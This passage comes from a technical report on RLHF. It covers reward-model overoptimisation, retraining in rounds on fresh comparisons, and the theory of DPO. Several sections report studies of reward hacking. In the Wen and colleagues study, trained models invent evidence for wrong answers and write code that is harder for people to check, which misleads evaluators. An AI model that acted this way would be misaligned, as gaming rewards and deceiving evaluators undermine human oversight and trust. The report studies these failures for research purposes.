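PPO: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

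The coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes the gain. Both coefficients have different values for the two methods, and this β is not the KL coefficient.

As an invented example for best-of-n, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of d² = 4, or about 148 samples, and its height is α²/(4β) = 1.

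| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score | Gain if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.16 |

The first 10 samples provide most of the benefit, and going from 148 to 60,000 samples loses a third of the benefit reached at 148. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples to reach.

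Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so their scores remained useful for longer. For PPO, the researchers could keep α the same for proxies of every size. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same small dataset didn't.

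The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

The best-of-n formula has good support, because the researchers chose it using results up to 1,000 samples and it then predicted results up to 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right for very small changes, since its slope is infinite at the start. The simulation also leaves out any gap between what labels reward and what people want. That gap is a separate problem, and it mattered in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

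### Remedies that need no new labels

The KL penalty is the standard precaution, but it does not correct the reward model's errors. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy converge sooner, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

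Limiting how far the policy moves from a reference model can still help. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared KL-penalised training with a method that has no reference model, on policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Training with the penalty remained stable, while the other method was prone to overoptimisation. Tightening PPO's clip range to as little as 0.0001 did not prevent overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, because many tiny updates can add up to a large change.

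The penalty can also fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no better than the base model. A policy can do this by very rarely giving a response with an extremely high score. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the result is mainly a warning about future reward models.

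Early stopping works only if developers know when to stop, and they can't determine that from the reward model's score alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward model's errors. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, stopping when the detector flagged reward hacking produced better responses than training with a KL penalty, as rated by GPT-4.

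Developers can combine several reward models into an ensemble instead of training a larger one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. If the five models score a response at 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 1.0, which is raised by the one suspiciously high score. Taking the lowest score gives 0.4, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives about 0.5.

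With best-of-n, these two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Plain averaging did overoptimise on the noisy labels. With PPO, the rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results came from a simulated judge, and Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after working with human comparisons. They pretrained five models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores differed much more on the responses of a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did best, but the members still shared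 some errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats that every member scored highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that combining reward models cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. On a summarising task with a 1-billion-parameter model, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as measured by a gold reward model. But the method also updates the reference model at each stage. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%, so the reweighting may account for less than half of the gain. Reweighting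 also can't help with responses that are absent from the old data.

### Do the remedies hold for stronger models?

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested newer models on creative writing. They trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters against AI judges with up to 14 billion, using a form of DPO that draws fresh pairs from the current policy. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes provided the gold ratings.

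Larger judges still helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. Among judges that gave only a verdict, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1488 to 1719 Elo points. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model did not help, and the weakest penalty tested gave the highest gold rating.

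Early stopping may matter more for larger policies. With judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end of the run. These judges were more accurate on fixed comparisons than judges that gave only a verdict, but the policies trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched tests. Accuracy on fixed comparisons is therefore an unreliable guide to which judge will work best in training.

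The gold judge may have been exploitable too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge also came from the same model family as the other judges and gave only verdicts, so it could have favoured policies trained with verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge for 80 comparisons, it preferred the stories from those policies 42 times, which is too close to half to show whether the gold judge was biased.

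Aouad and colleagues measured how far a fixed set of labels can go. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory gives the upper bound

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and moving beyond a KL divergence of about 7.6 cannot raise that limit. A million comparisons would raise it only to about 4.5σ.

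The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong, but the experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about how good the responses are, so it does not cover labelling that concentrates on the responses a trained policy has learned to produce.

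## Retraining in rounds on fresh comparisons

A reward model fails mainly on responses unlike the ones its raters judged, so the obvious remedy is to have raters judge the new responses too. Repeating this in rounds requires more decisions than a single pass through RLHF, and some choices can undo the benefit.

### The loop and its choices

1. Release the latest policies to raters. Developers choose how many versions to show at once. One version yields the most labels on the policy that matters now, but several versions give more varied responses and let raters compare them directly.
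2. Collect comparisons. Small, frequent batches stay close to the current policy. Large batches leave time to check the raters' work.
3. Merge the new comparisons with the old ones. Developers can keep everything, keep a sample, or train only on the newest batch. Keeping everything makes each round of reward-model training longer than the last.
4. Retrain the reward model. It can start again from a language model or continue from last round's weights. Restarting is fairly cheap, because one pass over the comparisons is usually enough.
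5. Retrain the policy against the new reward model. Restarting from the original policy repeats a lot of work but discards any bad habits. Continuing from the last policy saves the work and keeps the habits.
6. Check the new policy against the last one, then return to step 1. The reward model is the cheapest judge, but it is also the one that the policy has just learned to please. If the next batch includes responses from both versions, raters can make this check as part of step 2.

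### From continuous labels to batches

Researchers first collected human labels during training on tasks outside language, such as simulated robotics and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), three processes ran at once: the agent practised, people compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour, and a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The rate of labelling fell by about half each time the agent's total practice doubled. This schedule gave the reward model many comparisons early on and left some for behaviour the agent had yet to learn.

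The researchers also tested collecting every label at the beginning. Software supplied these labels, always preferring the clip with more true reward, so they contained no human error. The agents still did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. This is probably because a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so an agent can learn a lot from early clips about missing the ball but little about beating the opponent. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally needs to be "intertwined" with learning.

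OpenAI carried the idea over to language models in the experiment that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes. A formula set how many labels the system needed before episode n of PPO:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²).

N₀ is the number of labels collected before PPO began, N is the final number, and T is the number of episodes, two million. Halfway through, the last bracket equals 0.75, so three-quarters of the remaining labels had to be collected by then. Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels so far.

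Fresh labels helped with summarization but not with simpler style tasks. When the policy only had to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels collected during training worked no better than 5,000 labels on the original model's text. Raters split 50–50 on cheerfulness and 52–48 on description. For summaries, raters preferred the policy trained on 60,000 fresh labels to one trained on 60,000 labels on the original model's text. The paper reports its win rate on Reddit posts as 71% in one place and 64% in another, and on news articles as 65%. These numbers are rough. On the Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between training runs, and repeating runs with human raters was expensive.

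The continuous system was also difficult to run. Labelling, reward-model training and PPO depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. To find the bug, the researchers often had to switch back to fixed labels temporarily. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, had to check their work quickly, and by the time it detected a poor rater, the reward model could already have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers decided to use batches in future, collecting labels, freezing the reward model and then training the policy before collecting more labels.

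*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the project that made this change. Its researchers trained four generations of reward models, on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each time using every label collected so far. They called this the "offline setting", but in this report's terms it is periodic fresh labelling, because raters kept judging newer policies. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. By the counts in their appendix, fewer than a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a PPO policy.

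Slower batches left time to train raters, answer their questions in a shared chat room and give them regular feedback. To check for drift in the raters' standards, the researchers included comparisons between the same two sources, the supervised model and human-written summaries, in most batches. Because the sources stayed the same, a change in how often raters preferred one of them would have meant that the raters had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. Any team running the loop needs some check like this to tell whether the policy has improved or the raters have become more lenient.

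*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a later OpenAI project that collected comparisons over many rounds, using responses from the best policy at the time. The model summarised parts of a book and then summarised those summaries, so a new policy could change the later prompts as well as the responses.

### Anthropic's equal-size test

InstructGPT adds little evidence about repeated rounds, because Ouyang and colleagues report no test of what their few comparisons of PPO responses contributed.

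Anthropic retrained its models in rounds on fresh comparisons. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a policy trained to score highly would produce more of the high-scoring responses their data lacked, and that having people compare those responses would fill the gap.

The data changed as Bai and colleagues had hoped. Their final preference model scored responses in the online data highest, followed by those in the rejection-sampling data and then those in the base data. The model had trained on all three sets, so its scores are hardly independent evidence, but raters also clearly preferred policies trained with the online data to earlier ones trained without it. They preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers doubted that this would hold for real-world tasks.

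The researchers acknowledged that the comparison with the earlier policies was not fair. The newer policy's training used about 20% more data and made more passes over each batch, and its preference model had a context window of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement.

They therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. They trained one preference model on the base set of about 44,000 comparisons, all from the context-distilled model. They trained another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online sets. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each preference model with identical settings. Raters compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one whose preference model was trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues concluded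 that online training works, and that its gains do not come merely from more data or better settings.

The test shows that 44,000 comparisons can be more or less useful depending on which models wrote the responses, but it is weaker evidence for retraining every week. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs a reward model but no retrained policy, and the test did not separate the effect of that third from the effect of the online third. The two policies were also trained on partly different prompts, because the researchers drew each policy's prompts from its own set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues thought that their raters had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better for reasons unrelated to the policy.

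### Llama 2-Chat from V1 to V5

Meta ran the loop on a larger scale. Touvron and colleagues could train a better reward model with each weekly batch of comparisons, and its accuracy was still improving with more data when the project ended.

Each new version started again from the base model. The only things taken from earlier versions were comparisons and high-scoring responses to imitate. Through the third version, those responses came only from the previous version. RLHF-V3, for example, was trained only on samples from RLHF-V2.

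This may have made V3 worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poetry, even though the assistant kept improving overall. The team noticed the regression by reading outputs and did not establish its cause. But a model that restarts from the base and imitates only its predecessor's best answers has no direct way to learn something those answers lack. If V2's winning samples contained few good rhymes, V3 would have had few examples to learn from.

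From then on, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. Old comparisons would not have been enough, because they train the reward model, and in rejection sampling fine-tuning the policy learns only from the responses it imitates.

The improvement from V1 to V5 can't be credited to fresh labels alone, because the training method also changed. After V3, the team added Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning technique that helps the model keep following an instruction given at the start of a long conversation. After V4, it added PPO.

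Touvron and colleagues mostly chose among candidate models within a round by using their newest reward models, which saved time and money, and had people check the major versions later. They also scored the candidates with a more general reward model trained on public data, in case the policy was exploiting the in-house ones. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and they suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. In the next batch, they showed raters responses from both the new model and the previous one, which gave them a comparison "for free" on new prompts.

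How well Llama 2-Chat did against ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5, depends on the judge.

| Judge | Test | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | Successive versions, on 584 helpfulness and 1,586 safety prompts | Win rate above 50% on both after RLHF-V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same prompts, with the order of the responses shuffled | Win rate above 60% for the latest version, a smaller lead than Meta's reward models gave it |
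| People, three per prompt | The final 70-billion-parameter model, on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, and so 32.5% losses |

Excluding ties, people preferred Llama 2-Chat about 53% of the time. Its lead shrinks as the judge becomes more independent of the training. We would expect this if the policy had learned some of its reward models' quirks, but the human test also used different prompts. Those prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters agreed less when two models were as close as these. The human test compared Meta's final model with a competitor, so it doesn't measure how much each round contributed.

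### How quickly the gains shrink

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choices in the loop one at a time. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the simulated rater compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds, which would be very expensive with human raters.

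Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from the SFT model worked best. After one round, the policy's true score became negative when it moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, true scores stayed positive even at that distance, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

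Keeping all the comparisons helps partly because it provides more data. The fourth reward model trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did far better than the first-round model, which had the same number. That improvement must have come largely from which model's responses the rater judged. This supports Anthropic's result under more controlled conditions, because the simulated rater never changed, though the policy was less than a hundredth the size of Anthropic's.

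Keeping all the data requires more training. If each round adds an equal batch and the reward model restarts every time, four rounds take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches' worth of training instead of 4. To retain old information with less training, the researchers tried averaging the scores, or the weights, of successive reward models. With the 70-million-parameter models, this worked about as well as using the latest reward model alone. Combining the scores of the larger reward models helped more, and by the fourth round it worked nearly as well as keeping all the data.

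The choice of starting policy mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though its reward model kept receiving new labels. They also tried a compromise:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous result,

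where the terms are the policies' weights and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1, this is the same as continuing. The compromise improved steadily from round to round, but it did not catch up with restarting, and it could not rescue runs that had gone badly wrong.

One reason may be that a heavily optimised policy gives nearly the same answer every time. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so a better reward model helps little if the policy rarely produces good ones. Anthropic and Meta both restarted, and this experiment suggests they were right to, at least when the last policy may have been overoptimised. Restarting limits how much a policy can improve in one round, though, and Wolf and colleagues thought the compromise might overtake restarting after more rounds or with larger reward models.

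### Errors that raters share

The rater in that simulation was right by definition, but real raters make mistakes. Fresh labels can only bring the reward model closer to what raters choose. If most raters mistake the same kind of bad answer for a good one, another batch of comparisons will teach the reward model to prefer such answers more reliably.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot errors. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to decide which choice was right. In the other task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one.

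The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because they had seen that people mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

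| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

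Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but people approved of them more. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way choice, which is worse than guessing. The trained model learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers and to build consistent arguments around them. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

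Wen and colleagues trained for only one round, so the effect of further rounds is an inference. Going by the task-specific results, people would have accepted about 410 of 1,000 wrong answers to the reading questions before training and 650 after it. A team that fed those judgements into its next reward model would reward the language model for having become more misleading. The time limits probably made the problem worse, though paid raters are often in a hurry too. The evaluators also judged whether single answers were correct instead of comparing pairs.

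OpenAI's early work on summaries provides some evidence from a real loop, in which the policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels learned to copy whole sentences from its source. Copies made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Retraining the reward model on new labels nineteen times did not correct this, because the labels themselves favoured copying.

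The copied summaries were also more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from the supervised model. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, so the policy had arguably done what raters were told to reward. Clearer instructions and closer supervision, which the next project had, are a better response to this sort of error than another round of the same labels.

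AI can also help raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes research in which people who saw AI-written critiques of a program caught more bugs than people working alone. This addresses the weakness Wen and colleagues found, if the critiques are sound. A person who can't judge the program may not be able to judge the critique either, and the proposed answer is to have another AI criticise the critique.

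Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI responses, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. It argues that people may have no real opinion about a routine factual answer or a stock greeting. Asking the same person again later would help identify such items. The problem could grow as near-ties become more common from round to round, because a forced choice between two similar responses costs as much as a useful label but adds noise.

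### Less variety, and the cost of another round

Each round of reinforcement learning tends to make the policy's responses more alike. If both responses to the Moon-landing prompt give the same simple account in slightly different words, the reward model can learn almost nothing from the rater's choice about what makes an explanation good. As the policy improves, each new round of comparisons can therefore become less useful for training.

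Anthropic tried to counter this by showing raters several snapshots at once, from different points in a training run and from different rounds. Meta's mix of model versions and temperatures served the same purpose. Bai and colleagues said their approach only partly addressed the concern, and neither company published a test of how much variety its method preserved. Meta's trouble with rhymes suggests that a team also has to watch for skills that few of its prompts exercise, since the average score can rise while the model loses one of them.

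Labels also take time to arrive. If the policy keeps training while it waits for a batch, the comparisons will cover an older version's responses by the time they arrive, but pausing training leaves expensive hardware idle. Uneven labelling was already a problem in the 2017 experiments, where contractors sometimes supplied a burst of labels on similar behaviour. At Anthropic, generating many responses and picking the best one slowed conversations down, so the company raised the raters' pay to compensate.

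The cost has grown greatly since those first experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game took about $25 of computing and five hours of labelling, worth $36 at the US minimum wage. Three years later, the training data for OpenAI's Reddit summaries took thousands of hours of raters' time, and one reinforcement learning run on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. A team that restarts its policy every round pays for a run like that each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the expense of collecting comparisons and the need to collect them on the current model as intertwined problems. They conflict here because slower rounds are cheaper and easier to check, but raters are then judging outputs from a model that is already out of date.

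## Training directly on a fixed set of comparisons

Each round of RLHF takes a lot of compute, partly because developers have to train a reward model and then run it while the policy writes new responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can skip both steps by training the policy directly on comparisons, using almost the same loss that trains a reward model.

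### From reward to loss

DPO has the same goal as the PPO runs described earlier, which is to get the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward function r, the policy that achieves this is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

This policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals π*, so no other policy does better.

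In the earlier toy case, the reference model produced the plain Moon story half the time, the story scored 2, the physics lecture scored 0, and β was 1. Z is therefore 0.5 × exp(2) + 0.5 × exp(0), or about 4.19. The best policy produces the story with probability 0.5 × exp(2) / 4.19, which is the 88% found before.

With real models, nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible responses to add up. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

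r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Z(x) term is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss,

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))),

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected. This is the reward model's loss, with β times a log probability ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses nothing in principle. Any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this form, differing only by a constant for each prompt, and such a constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

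Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected one about a twentieth. Multiplying the log ratios by β gives implied scores of 0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5, so the predicted preference is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log ratios were 0, the prediction was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

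As with a reward model, a 73% preference among raters corresponds to a score difference of 1. That requires a gap of 10 between the log ratios when β is 0.1, but only 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in PPO.

The policy learns most from the comparisons it gets wrong, as a reward model does, because those comparisons get more weight in training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

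### What the shortcut saves

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO requires four models in memory at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. It also skips generating text during training, the slow step that Meta's engineers had to work around for Llama 2-Chat. Because DPO is simpler, developers have fewer settings to tune, each of which takes a lot of compute to test on a large model.

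Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. In later experiments, methods that use fresh samples have often done better.

DPO also lets a small team reuse public comparisons, though these usually contain another model's responses. If the team doesn't have that model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend that it first train its own model to imitate the preferred responses, then use the trained model as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

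### Where the probability can go

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Log ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen response has fallen to 37% of its original probability. When both responses become less likely, other responses that do not appear in the loss must become more likely.

An example with three responses and invented numbers shows how bad this can get. Suppose raters have compared the Moon story only with the lecture, but the reference model also occasionally claims that the landing was faked.

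| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain story | 49% | 80% | 8% |
| Physics lecture | 49% | 18% | 1.8% |
| Claim that the landing was faked | 2% | 2% | 90.2% |

Both policies make the story 4.4 times as probable as the lecture, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy A's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.21, and policy B's is 3.23. In a PPO run, policy B would produce the false claim nine times out of ten, and the reward model's score and the KL penalty would both apply to that claim. DPO never samples from the policy, so it can restrain the policy only on responses in the dataset.

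Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this weakness in terms of coverage. A dataset covers a policy well if the policy seldom favours responses that the data's source would hardly ever produce. Formally, the ratio

π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

must never exceed some constant C, where μ is the distribution that the responses in the dataset came from. If they came from the reference model in the table, the ratio for policy B reaches 90.2 / 2, or about 45. Global coverage means that a single C works for every possible policy. In this example C = 50 is enough, because the rarest response has a probability of 2%.

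For a real assistant, C would be enormous. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 experiments, in which the trained policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy. A dataset sampled from the starting policy would therefore be very unlikely to include such responses.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Let ε be the average squared error of the reward implied by the policy, measured on responses from the reference model. With global coverage, the policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C√ε. Without it, a policy can have a tiny ε and still be infinitely bad by the original objective. Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference model can produce only two. If the implied rewards for those two are slightly too low, their probabilities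 add up to less than 1. The remaining probability goes to the third response, and because the reference model can't produce it, the KL divergence is infinite.

Training with a reward model and fresh samples needs only local coverage, which means the ratio has to be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy for those scores has a divergence of at most 2R/β, so the data don't have to cover policies beyond that limit. With R = 2 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, for example, the limit is 200.

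This advantage depends on the limit on scores, because reinforcement learning would fail in the same way if a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, but the reward implied by a DPO policy has no natural limit, because a log ratio can be arbitrarily large. The proof shows only that DPO can fail badly, not that it usually does. Real language models give every response at least a minute probability, so the divergence would be very large rather than infinite. Local coverage can be poor too, since a modest KL divergence still allows an exponentially large ratio on some responses.

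Training on the story and the lecture also changes the network's probabilities for all other responses, so the result depends heavily on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, using comparisons of only 50 of them. DPO lowered the average probability of the preferred responses but raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. A falling probability for preferred responses is therefore not always a bad sign. In another simulation, 500 responses had no features in common and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the comparisons contained no information about their quality.

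Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) as a remedy. It applies the DPO loss to the old comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels or scores. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. These results support the coverage argument, but HyPO still did worse than PPO. The researchers concluded that their theory might not explain the whole benefit of online training, and suggested that a separate reward model may generalise better.

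### Why a reward model can help at all

It is odd that a reward model helps, since it learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses and its scores add no human judgement. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two-stage method and DPO end with the same policy if policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution at each stage. This holds no matter how few comparisons there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses.

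In practice, the two methods gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both methods so that the algorithm could not explain any difference. The offline policy trained on the original comparisons. For the online policy, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries. A round of online training, with no new human data, also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

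The team then tested several explanations. Weak control of KL divergence could not be the full explanation, because both methods used the same form of regularisation. The online policy also did not seem to benefit just from having more samples, since nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped. Reward models did predict held-out comparisons better than DPO policies, and they were better at picking the best of many new responses. But that difference also needed explaining, because both had started from the same model and trained on the same data.

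Swamy and colleagues answer that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for a finished summary, such as whether it is short and includes the main point. A policy has to choose each next word, taking into account all the ways the summary could continue. DPO scores a response by adding up these word-by-word decisions, so it has to learn the harder task directly from the comparisons. The two-stage method learns the simple rule first, then searches only for policies that score well under it. Learning the rule first adds no information, but it rules out many policies that fit the comparisons without following any simple rule.

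If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and the researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and an online round improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match, in order, those of a particular human-written summary. A model could judge by this standard only if it knew the human summary, and then it could simply write that summary out. An online round brought no improvement on this task. A further pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not reached the highest possible score.

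These are good tests, but they cover one kind of task and small models. Under the theory, the gap should also close with enough comparisons, but it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of data. They interpret this as a sign that even the full dataset was far too small. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it. That explanation concerns fresh samples rather than fresh labels. New human comparisons add information, so they could help even where judging is as hard as writing.

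### DPO in rounds

DPO is only a loss, so it can also run online if developers keep replacing the pairs it trains on.

| Method | Responses | Source of preferences | Fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | Fixed pairs | Raters, before training | No |
| HyPO | Fixed pairs, plus fresh samples for the KL penalty | Raters, before training | No |
| *RLHF Workflow* | New pairs in each of three rounds | A fixed reward model | No |
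| Llama 3.1 | New pairs in each of six rounds | Raters | Yes |

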